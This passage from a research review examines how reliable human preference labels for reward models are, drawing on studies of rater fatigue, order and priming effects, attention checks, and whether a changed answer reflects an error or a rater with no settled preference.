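These are the only hourly figures for preference labels, but they are hard to use. Du doesn't define "quality" or give the length of the sessions. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the loss is steady, a rater making simple choices would lose 0.24 in three hours, a serious problem. If the decline mostly happens in the last half hour of a long day, a shorter session would avoid it. Du also inferred fatigue from the decline, but boredom would produce the same figures. As with the self-agreement results, a different group of five people used each format, so the sliders' advantage could come from the people who used them.

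### Position in a grading queue

Studies of grading are much larger. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (2023), Pei, Wang and Li analysed eight years of marks from a large US university that uses Canvas, an online system where students submit work and graders open the submissions one after another. The main analysis of grading order covers about 4.4 million submissions, in queues of 5 to 60 per grader.

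The table compares scores at each position in the queue with scores for the first ten, in standard deviations, after adjusting for differences between students such as their previous grades.

| Position in the queue | All submissions | Order unrelated to surname | Graded from Z to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
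| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

Canvas sorted submissions by surname by default, but the other two columns show that scores also fell when the order had little to do with surnames and when graders started from Z. The decline therefore can't be explained by students with late surnames doing worse. According to KQED, Canvas added an option to shuffle the order in May 2024, after the company saw a draft of the study.

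It is less clear that the graders were getting tired, because Pei and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and practice could also lower scores if graders become better at finding mistakes. They argue against the practice explanation because students complained more about grades from late in the queue, even after adjusting for the score. There were about 3 more regrade requests per 1,000 submissions at positions 51–60 than at positions 1–10.

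However, this could partly result from how Pei and colleagues determined the grading order. They ordered submissions by when the grader last changed the grade, so if a student complains and the grader revises the mark, that submission moves to the end. Complaints could therefore cause late positions as well as result from them.

The scores have a similar problem because graders in the "unrelated to surname" group moved between submissions as they liked, not in a randomized order. Some may have left weak or confusing work until last. Work that students hand in late also tends to be worse. Pei and colleagues removed the latest 10% of submissions and still found a drop of 0.18 standard deviations at positions 51–60, so late work explains only a little of the drop.

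If some of the drop is real, it could affect preference labels that developers derive from single scores. Suppose a rater whose repeated scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.80 scores one response near the start of a queue and an equally good one near the end. With a drop of 0.21 standard deviations, the earlier response would get the higher score about 63% of the time instead of 50%.

### Changing the length of the shift

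Researchers can avoid many of these problems by varying how long people work and checking their scores against known answers. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) did this for the TOEFL speaking test in *A Study on the Impact of Fatigue on Human Raters*. They compared 72 raters under four schedules that differed in total hours worked per day and time spent scoring without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers, including 5,446 that already had a "true" score the researchers could use to measure accuracy.

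Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent than those on longer ones. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours in three two-hour sessions.

This is better evidence than a decline over a queue, because the schedule changed and the order of the answers is less likely to explain the result. It still doesn't separate tiredness from boredom, since long sessions can cause both. The distinction may not matter much to a company deciding how long its raters should work, but it does matter if the company wants to know whether raters need rest or more varied work.

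The result might not fully apply to preference labels. TOEFL raters score short spoken answers using a detailed guide, which they can rely on when tired. Raters choosing the better of two long responses have less guidance, so fatigue could affect them more. "Accuracy" also has no clear meaning when there is no true score, and the closest equivalent is how often raters give their own usual answer. To measure how fatigue changes this, researchers would need the same people to compare the same pairs when fresh and when tired, which nobody seems to have done.

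### How order and selection can mimic fatigue

A study of judges shows that an apparent fatigue effect can have another cause. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break.

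Danziger and colleagues suggest that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then increasingly choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. The researchers support this with the finding that favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones) and needed longer written verdicts. They did not measure how tired or hungry the judges were, and they present the explanation as speculation.

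Critics have offered two other explanations, one of which is the order of the cases. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole anyway, usually went last in each session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remains after adjusting for whether the prisoner had a lawyer, but according to *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016), they didn't report whether it was as large as before the adjustment.

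Glöckner's own explanation is based on when judges choose to take a break. He simulated a judge who never gets tired and hears cases in random order, but who avoids starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings take longer, so the judge tends to postpone those cases. In one version, 12% of the favourable cases and 46% of the unfavourable ones would fit in the last five minutes of a session. The last rulings before a break are therefore mostly rejections, and a postponed case often becomes the first one after it. The simulated approval rate fell steeply within each session and jumped back after the break, much like the real rate.

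This version requires the judge to guess roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight from his simulation, he still found a decline, but only of about 15 percentage points. This decline came from leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis did, combined with a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other. His simulation therefore shows that selection could explain a lot of the pattern, but not that it did.

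The size of the effect is also a reason to doubt it. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, far larger than most psychological effects. *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, an essay in Nautilus, argues that no psychological mechanism could plausibly produce such a large decline. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) also doubts the effect and objects to its use as an argument for putting AI into courts.

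Danziger and colleagues' explanation draws on ego depletion, the idea that decisions and self-control use up a limited mental resource. The evidence for this idea is weak. Glöckner cites a project in which 23 laboratories ran the same experiment with 2,142 people in total and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. An earlier review, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25.

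These results mean we shouldn't assume that a rater's judgment gets worse after a dozen comparisons, but they don't show that people can label texts for eight hours without getting worse. Ego depletion experiments typically test whether a few minutes of self-control affect the next task, whereas the TOEFL study compared whole working days.

The same kind of selection can easily happen in labelling. Suppose half of the raters are careful and take 90 seconds per comparison, while the other half take 30 seconds. In an hour, the careful raters finish 40 comparisons and the quick ones 120. If careful raters give their usual answer 85% of the time and quick raters 65%, the average is 75% for the first 40 comparisons and 65% for the rest. A graph of consistency against position would show a sudden drop after the 40th comparison, even though no rater became less consistent.

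If raters stop when they feel tired, the later comparisons come mostly from people who cope well with long sessions, which can hide the effect of fatigue. To measure this effect more reliably, researchers should compare early and late labels from the same rater, with the items in random order and a fixed number of comparisons for everyone.

### How raters read two responses

De Langis and colleagues studied attention by recording what raters read. They took 1,000 prompts, each with two responses, from the helpfulness data collected by Bai and colleagues. Three raters compared each pair of responses, and each rater judged ten pairs. All the text on the screen was blurry until raters moved the mouse over it. The software recorded when the mouse entered and left each part of the text, which gave an estimate of how long the rater spent on each word.

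The researchers ignored stays on a word that lasted less than 160 milliseconds, which is too short for reading, or more than 4 seconds, when the person had probably stopped reading. They counted a section (the prompt or one of the responses) as re-read if the participant went to another section and came back for at least a second.

Participants re-read something in 54% of comparisons. They re-read the response they went on to choose in 38%, the prompt in 26% and the rejected response in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, which suggests that many were checking a decision they had nearly made.

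Re-reading was more common among participants who agreed with each other. Other signs of effort went with disagreement:

| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant. Raters who disagreed were also more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which happened in about 18% of all comparisons.

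Re-reading goes with agreement and longer paths go with disagreement, even though every return makes the path longer. A plausible explanation is that one return is usually a quick check, while several returns suggest that the rater can't decide. The differences are small. The gap in the number of moves is only about 0.14 standard deviations, which is too small to identify individual unreliable labels.

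### Slow reading and hard items

When two responses are about equally good, a careful rater takes longer to decide, and raters are more likely to disagree with each other. The difficulty of the item then causes both the slow reading and the disagreement, so the link between them doesn't mean that raters should read faster.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that half of the pairs are fairly clear. Raters read these at 280 milliseconds per word, and two raters agree on 75% of them. The other half are very close, so raters read them more slowly, at 365 milliseconds per word, and agree on only 50%. The average reading time would be 314 milliseconds per word when raters agree and 337 when they disagree. These averages almost exactly match what de Langis and colleagues found, even though reading speed has no effect on anyone's answer in this example.

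De Langis and colleagues compared raters who agreed with raters who disagreed across all the pairs, so the analysis can't distinguish the effect of a slow reader from that of a hard item. A better test would check whether the slowest of the three people who judged each pair was more likely to be outvoted. Participants did re-read about equally often whether the two responses were similar or different in meaning, but this doesn't show that difficulty is irrelevant, because two responses can say very different things and still be equally good.

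Tired people may also read slowly, but the study provides little evidence about fatigue because each participant made only ten comparisons. Participants also didn't repeat any comparisons, so we don't know whether raters who re-read are more likely to give the same answer a week later.

### Skipping the end

Participants often chose before they had finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response, but skipped more and more towards the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose.

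De Langis and colleagues suggest that people recognize a poor response early and stop reading it. This is often reasonable, because a response that starts by misunderstanding the question is unlikely to become good by the end. But some raters may reject a response because they missed the best part of it, and we can't determine how often this happens from the mouse records alone.

If raters regularly stop reading before the end, their judgments will favour responses that make a good impression early. They would overrate a response that begins confidently and ends with a serious mistake, and underrate one that ends with an important warning. Collecting more labels would not fix this, since most raters would be skipping the same part. Skipping the same part could also increase agreement between raters, which might be why the share of words read had no clear relation to agreement.

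The mouse tracking may have made people skip more than usual. Seven of the 68 people who answered a survey after a pilot version complained about it, mainly because it slowed them down. With ordinary text, raters might read further, or they might skim in ways that a mouse can't record.

### What attention checks catch and miss

Companies that collect labels often try to detect inattentive raters with attention checks, which are items with a known answer hidden among the real ones. A company might instruct the rater to choose response B regardless of its content, or pair a good response with one about a different subject. Companies may also reject labels that raters submit too quickly.

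These checks work well against people who don't read at all, but are much less effective against occasional lapses. Someone who clicks at random between two options has only a 6% chance of passing four checks. A rater who loses concentration on 20% of items and guesses on those will fail only 10% of the checks, because half of the guesses are right, and has a 66% chance of passing all four. About 10% of that rater's labels on clear comparisons will be random errors.

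A company would need 29 checks to have a 95% chance of catching this rater at least once. But a careful rater who clicks the wrong button 2% of the time would have a 44% chance of failing at least one of the 29, so the company would do better to estimate each rater's failure rate over many sessions than to exclude people for a single mistake.

Time limits have similar weaknesses. A minimum time catches a rater who answers in three seconds, but not one who leaves the page open while looking at their phone. De Langis and colleagues used a more direct test, removing the 1.9% of comparisons in which the participant had read less than 10% of the words. Some of these were probably accidental clicks. A rater who read 15% of the words would still have passed. Even a low cut-off can remove a fair judgment, for example when a rater sees within a few words that one response is in the wrong language.

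Researchers can also look for long runs of the same answer, as Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend. This check works better for comparisons than for sentiment labels if the researcher randomizes which response appears on the left. A rater who judges the content should then choose the same side about twice in a row on average, so a run of 15 is very suspicious. The check won't detect a bored rater who always picks the longer response, because the longer response keeps changing sides.

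De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the end of each response to encourage them to read both in full. This seems worth trying, although raters may read to answer the questions instead of to judge the responses, and the questions add to the work that tires them.

Attention checks are least useful for detecting systematic changes in judgment. A tired rater who has started to prefer short responses can still follow an instruction to choose B and notice that an answer about gardening doesn't address a question about tax. They would pass every check, but their labels would push the reward model towards shorter responses.

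## Do the texts just read affect the next judgment?

The texts just read probably affect the next judgment, although the measured effects are mostly small and their direction depends on the task. People who score essays or the emotion in speech tend to give an item a higher score if they have just given high scores to others. People who choose between two labels tend to switch labels from one item to the next. Nobody seems to have tested whether judging one pair of chatbot responses affects the choice in the next pair.

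### Three order effects

Suppose a rater is scoring how happy or sad texts seem, and has just read a very sad one. The next text is neutral. Three effects could change its score:

- **Assimilation** makes the neutral text seem sadder. The rater may still have sad thoughts in mind, which psychologists call affective priming, or may start from the last score and adjust it too little.
- **Contrast** makes the neutral text seem happier, because the rater compares it with the sad one.
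- **The gambler's fallacy** makes the rater avoid repeating a label. Someone who expects as many happy texts as sad ones may feel that another sad one is unlikely. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found this pattern in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for these effects with a simple formula:

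current score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × expert score + noise

The expert score controls for the current text's actual sentiment. If β₁ is positive, the rater is assimilating. A negative β₁ could mean contrast or the gambler's fallacy. To tell these apart, we could look at sad texts that the rater mistakenly labelled as happy. Contrast with the sad text should make the next label happier, while reluctance to repeat "happy" should make it sadder.

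A positive β₁ can also appear when the previous text has no effect on the next judgment. A generous rater gives many high scores in a row, and so does a rater who is in a good mood for half an hour. Researchers can subtract each rater's average score to remove lasting generosity, but the effect of a temporary mood is harder to remove. A better test replaces the rater's own score for the previous text with someone else's, which the rater's generosity or mood can't influence.

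### Faces after happy and sad faces

Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019), in *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, studied ratings of faces rather than texts. They started with photographs of actors posing as happy, sad, angry or neutral, and used a generative model to create expressions in between. Crowdworkers rated each face on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.

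In one experiment, 49 people rated two sets of 40 faces. They agreed slightly more when everyone saw a set in the same order (a kappa of 0.25) than when each person saw it in one of five orders (0.22). Another measure also showed less disagreement when the order was the same, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Shen and colleagues then counted how many happy or unhappy faces had come just before each neutral face. Across ten random orderings, the correlation between this count and the neutral face's rating ranged from −0.19 to 0.33. It was statistically significant in four of the ten, always in the direction of assimilation. The correlation varied partly because some "neutral" faces looked more cheerful than others and could follow a run of happy faces by chance.

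The last experiment avoided this problem by showing the same neutral face to some people after two, three or four happy faces, and to others after the same number of unhappy faces. Ratings of neutral faces correlated positively with the label the person had just given, at between 0.06 and 0.13. Correlations with the expression the researchers had generated for the previous face were also mostly positive, but not statistically significant. These correlations are more informative because a person's general tendency to rate generously can't affect them.

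No face's ratings differed significantly between the two conditions after correction for multiple tests. With about ten ratings per condition, a difference had to be at least about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant even without the correction. Shen and colleagues' percentages imply that 53 comparisons went toward assimilation, 35 went the other way and 8 were ties. If there were no effect and the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

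Some faces consistently got higher ratings after unhappy faces, which suggests contrast. Assimilation may therefore be more common than contrast without happening in every case. We also can't assume that the results apply to chatbot responses, since people take in a face at a glance but need time to read and evaluate a text.

### Short texts and essays

Mathur and colleagues found that crowdworkers choosing between two labels were less likely to choose the one they had just used. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, the effect (β₁, on the log-odds scale) was −0.17 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another and −0.57 when they judged which of two events happened first. For an item on which a worker would otherwise be evenly split, −0.57 means choosing a label about 43% of the time after using it and 57% of the time after using the other one. For −0.17, the figures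 are 48% and 52%.

When workers scored machine translations on a 100-point scale, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by only 0.03 standard deviations among the more reliable workers, but by 0.19 among workers whose data the researchers would normally reject. Among the reliable workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

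A much larger study found assimilation in essay scores. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to a short English essay in a Chinese university entrance exam. If a rater's previous nine essays had all received high scores, the next essay scored about 1.8 points out of 20 (0.4 standard deviations) higher than if none had. Nine high scores in a row are very rare. When four of the nine scores were high rather than one, a more ordinary difference, the next essay scored about 0.6 points higher.

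The effect ranged from close to zero for some raters to more than twice the average for others, and experienced raters were less susceptible. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for each rater's average strictness, but not for temporary changes in it. A rater who was more lenient for an afternoon could also give a run of high scores. The researchers report that the errors in neighbouring scores looked independent, which is evidence against large swings in strictness, though smaller ones could still matter over nine essays.

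Several older experiments found contrast instead. In one, college students gave the same mediocre essays higher scores after reading poor essays than after reading good ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that professionals assimilate because they work quickly and almost automatically through very similar essays on one topic. If they are right, assimilation might be weaker for chatbot responses, since the topic may change from one response to the next, for example from tax to gardening.

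### Polish texts seen twice

A study of Polish internet comments comes closest to testing whether order explains within-rater variability. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP*, recruited 40 people, who each rated an average of about 790 comments from a set of 1,000. The comments came from news, sport and lifestyle forums and averaged about 25 words. People scored each one from 0 to 10 on 26 scales, such as joy, anger, irony and how negative it was.

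Some comments appeared more than once. The researchers picked three of the 40 raters at random and compared their first and second scores:

| Scale | Exact self-agreement | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 42% | 85% |
| Positive | 59% | 91% |
| Joy | 76% | 94% |
| Surprise | 53% | 87% |

The raters often changed a score, but usually by only one point. Even the exact-agreement figures overstate their consistency, because many of the matches were zeros. If we leave out comments that a rater scored zero for negativity both times, exact self-agreement on that scale falls to between 15% and 22%. But earlier raters had disagreed about most of the comments, as in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, so these comments may be harder to score than average.

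Raters changed more negativity scores when the repeat fell on a different day, and a larger share of the changes were towards a less negative score. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest that the raters gradually became hardened to unpleasant content. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar decline within a single batch. In that study, 908 people labelled tweets in batches of 50 and were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to call the last tweet offensive than the first. The researchers suspect fatigue or boredom. Under either explanation, the cause would be how much a person has already read, rather than what the previous text was like.

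To test for an effect of the previous texts, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues calculated a score they call "back saturation" from the rater's negativity ratings for the last five comments:

back saturation = 3 × N₁ + 2 × N₂ + N₃ + N₄ + N₅

Here N₁ is the rating of the comment just before, N₂ the rating of the one before that, and so on. If the last five ratings were 3, 5, 3, 2 and 7, with 7 the most recent, the score is 21 + 4 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 36. The maximum is 80. The researchers calculated the score for both appearances of a comment and checked whether an increase in the score from the first appearance to the second was associated with a more negative second rating, as assimilation would predict.

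The paper reports no clear effect in its results section, except that when a comment's second rating was exactly one point more negative than its first, the second appearance had relatively often followed more negative comments. The discussion section presents this exception as a general finding that raters tend to give a more negative rating when the preceding comments are more negative.

The results section is the better guide. The exception covers only one size of change, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers count a one-point difference as agreement. They report no statistical test for the exception, and when many sizes of change are examined separately, one may well show a pattern by chance. Back saturation also depends on the rater's own ratings, so a rater who was harsher on the second day would raise both the score and the repeated rating. But with only three raters, the study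 can't rule out an effect.

### Emotion in speech

The largest datasets are of speech. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 890,000 ratings of English podcast clips and 148,000 of Mandarin ones. Most raters heard the clips in random order and scored them from 1 to 7 for how positive, active and dominant the speaker sounded.

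The researchers looked for cases where a rater had scored at least three clips in the past two minutes, all 1 or 2 or all 6 or 7. They compared the rater's next score with other people's average score for the same clip. Raters scored the next clip higher than other people did after giving only high scores, and lower after giving only low scores. After middling scores, the difference was close to zero. An earlier paper on the English clips, *Analyzing the Effect of Affective Priming on Emotional Annotations* (2023), reports the same pattern.

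A rater who gives almost everything a 6 or 7 would produce the same result without assimilation, so this is weaker evidence of assimilation than it looks. Comparing the rater's scores with other people's doesn't correct for that habit. A more convincing test would use other people's scores for the preceding clips as well as the current one. Extreme runs are also rare, preceding fewer than 1% of the English ratings of how active the speaker sounded.

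Martinez-Lucas and colleagues found that models trained on the clips most affected by the bias performed best at recognizing emotion. The advantage came from clips with extreme labels, which may be easier to recognize, so the result doesn't mean that the bias is helpful.

One rater in the Estonian subjectivity study thought that a run of subjective texts had made the next one seem more objective, which would be a contrast effect. This is only one person's impression, but Gailit and colleagues gave each rater the texts in a different random order, and they suggest that such effects could explain some of the disagreement between raters.

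### What random order can and cannot do

Randomizing the order stops one item from always following another only if each rater gets a separate order. Researchers often shuffle a batch once and show everyone the same order. In the translation data, texts that followed a highly rated translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than texts that followed a poorly rated one. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12, since all the workers had read the same text just before. Some of the gap could be due to chance in the order of the translations, but adding more workers would not remove that either.

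When raters see the texts in separate orders, one may read a text after a good example and another after a bad one. These effects tend to cancel out in the average, but each label still contains some noise. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the order is random, the previous score adds a variance of about β₁² to each rating. This is less than 0.1% of the total variance for β₁ = 0.03 and nearly 4% for β₁ = 0.19. Averaging 15 raters with separate orders would divide this added variance by 15.

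Shen and colleagues point out that large emotion datasets often have only one or two raters per item. Each item's average then includes very few different orders, so an individual label can still be biased. They recommend recording the order in which raters see the items and assigning several raters to each of several orders, so that researchers can measure the effect.

Random order also can't remove a shift that affects every item. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical antithesis in research papers, two people marked examples they found annoying. One marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The overall rate is therefore hard to trust, but comparisons between types of example are safer because the random order spread each type across the sessions.

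Sometimes the previous item helps a rater judge the next one. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, had people rate the emotion in clips from monologues, either shuffled or in their original order. Raters agreed with each other more when the clips were shuffled, but their ratings were closer to the speakers' own ratings when they heard the clips in order. Similarly, a rater judging the fifth response in a chatbot conversation needs to have read the first four.

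### Pairs of chatbot responses

Researchers often shuffle which response appears as A and which as B. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did this when three people compared 150 pairs. If a rater tends to choose one side, shuffling keeps that habit from favouring one model, but it doesn't control the order in which the rater sees the pairs.

If the previous pair makes a rater more generous to both responses in the next one, the effect cancels out, as it does for mood. Other effects would not cancel:

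- **Side of the screen.** A rater who has chosen A three times may feel that it is time for B. If the researcher shuffles the sides, this adds noise but favours no kind of response.
- **Features.** After several very long responses, a medium-length one may seem short, which could change whether the rater prefers it to a shorter alternative.
- **Strength of preference.** After a pair with an obvious winner, a moderate difference may look small, so the rater chooses "slightly better" instead of "much better". This matters when developers discard mild preferences.

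To estimate how much the first of these might contribute to within-rater variability, we can borrow the stronger of the two-label results, −0.57. A rater who would normally choose a response 73% of the time would choose it about 67% of the time after just choosing the same side, and 78% after just choosing the other. If they judged the pair twice, after different preceding pairs, they would agree with themselves about 60% of the time instead of 61%. An effect of this size would explain very few of the reversals in repeated comparisons.

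The effects on features and strength of preference are harder to predict. In a 2011 study by Yigal Attali, assimilation was weaker when the gaps between essays were longer. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had to read two whole responses before each choice, which takes much longer than rating a short clip. But a rater reads the second response in a pair straight after the first, so the strongest order effects may occur within a pair.

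To test whether earlier pairs affect later judgments, researchers could show raters the same pair in two sessions, once after several pairs of long responses and once after several pairs of short ones. If contrast affects the choice, raters who dislike long answers should choose the longer response more often after the long pairs, because it would seem less excessive, while raters who like long answers should choose it less often, because it would seem less thorough. These reactions could cancel out across raters, so researchers would need to repeat the test enough times with each rater to analyse each person's choices separately.

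## Is a changed answer an error or a sign of no settled preference?

Both probably happen, but nobody knows how often each occurs in preference labels. A rater who chooses response A on Monday and response B on Thursday may have a settled preference for A and have made a mistake on Thursday. They may instead have formed a new judgment each day from whatever they noticed. Or they may have had no preference on either day and picked a response because the task required one.

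Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that AI developers have neglected the last two possibilities, although social scientists have studied them for sixty years. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

### Three explanations for a reversal

If a changed answer is an error, the rater has a stable preference but sometimes misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. With more care, the rater would report that preference more often.

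The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked. In a related model by the political scientist John Zaller, people hold many considerations that point in different directions, and answer from the ones that come to mind. Suppose a rater compares two responses about leaving a job, one with thorough advice and one that is more encouraging. The rater may sincerely choose the thorough one just after being let down by a vague answer, and the encouraging one after a discouraging day.

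A changed answer may mean that the person has no settled preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, for many people and issues, answers to the same policy question on different occasions were almost uncorrelated. He concluded that these people had no opinion and answered anyway, and he called such answers "non-attitudes". Political scientists have disputed how common these are. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague survey questions, which would make it a form of error.

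The explanation affects what a developer should do with the labels. If reversals are errors, collecting 100 labels for a pair will reveal the raters' real preference. If raters construct their answers when asked, 100 labels will show their average answer under their working conditions, and different instructions might change which text wins. The developer then has to decide which conditions should count, perhaps those of a user who needs the advice.

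If raters have no preference between two responses, 100 labels for that pair will split about evenly, which describes the pair accurately. But most pairs get only a few labels. A single label trains the reward model to score one response higher, even though the rater had no preference.

### The random utility reply

It doesn't follow from a reversal that the rater had no preference. In random utility theory, the value a person places on an option has a fixed part and a part that varies from one occasion to the next:

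U_A = r_A + ε_A

The rater chooses A whenever U_A is greater than U_B. With a suitable distribution for the random part, ε, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater who chooses A 75% of the time then has a score difference of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, which is a measurable weak preference. Under this theory, the other 25% of choices need not be mistakes, and having no preference means a score difference of zero.

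I think this reply is right, provided the 75% is stable. Suppose a rater chooses A 90% of the time after thinking about accuracy and 60% after thinking about warmth. If half the labels come from each situation, the average is 75%, but it would change if the developer rewrote the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that researchers could extend models of random noise, but they similarly argue that many of the distortions are systematic.

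A rater's 75% chance of choosing the better response is also hard to measure. Researchers would need about 30 answers from one rater to one pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss, and the rater would soon remember the pair. They therefore have to combine answers across many pairs, but then they can't tell weak preferences from missing ones. A rater could agree with themselves 62.5% of the time by choosing the better response 75% of the time on every pair, or by never changing their answer on a quarter of the pairs and choosing at random on the rest.

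### Large differences in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. One was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people held conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this format adds some noise to each person's scores, because it is more demanding than choosing the best response.

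The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains judgments of harm, which are related to preference labels but not the same. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 user prompts, rather than a chatbot's responses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted how often the scores differed by at least 15 points.

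| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| At least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Average gap among those | 34 points | 42 points |

The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people.

The cutoff makes these percentages hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points partly because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores for similar items. If those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, whatever their cause. The size of the largest differences is more informative than how many exceed the cutoff.

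Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the 71 pairs with different responses, the rater may have thought one response was better.

An appendix to the paper reports a much larger count for PRISM at the same similarity cutoff: 43,933 pairs, 55% of which have scores that differ by at least 15 points. The count is probably larger because it includes pairs of different models' answers to the same prompt. A PRISM conversation could open with four responses, which make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs. We would expect people to score different models' answers differently, so the 55% is weak evidence of inconsistency.

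### The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

The more convincing cases are the 44 in which the same person gave different scores to the same response from the same model. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points. The largest came from the rater who scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four groups:

| Group | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
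| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

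Ghafouri and colleagues picked these cases because the scores differed, so the 57% doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. They acknowledge that the cases can't give a base rate. The 44 large gaps would be a serious problem if raters scored 100 identical repeats, but would be 4.4% if they scored 1,000. The three scores for the greeting also form three pairs, so one person probably accounts for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

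The classification depends on the researchers' judgment about what raters could plausibly care about. They considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether several standards could conflict, and whether a stable preference was plausible. If they could not think of a reason to prefer one score over another, they usually called the case a non-attitude.

The researchers then found that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, and that none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based cases were. They present this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But they had used generic content as one of the features for identifying non-attitudes, so a strong association was almost guaranteed.

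The scores have other possible explanations. PRISM participants saw several responses together, and a stock greeting might look dull beside a warm one but excellent beside a refusal. A rater who scores responses relative to the others shown is influenced by context but still has a preference.

Some of the repeated ratings may have been made on the same occasion. After the opening turn, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side, and a message such as "thank you" could easily produce the same reply twice. If a participant gave those identical replies different scores, the difference could reflect carelessness but not a change of mind from one day to another.

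Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of these raters may have left it there.

### The same request in different words

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording affected the scores. They judged three of the seven pairs to be equivalent requests. Across these pairs, 70.8% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

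| Topic of the two prompts | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to one of the reactor prompts and 0 to the other. Both asked how to increase a reactor's power by manipulating its boron while defeating its safety systems.

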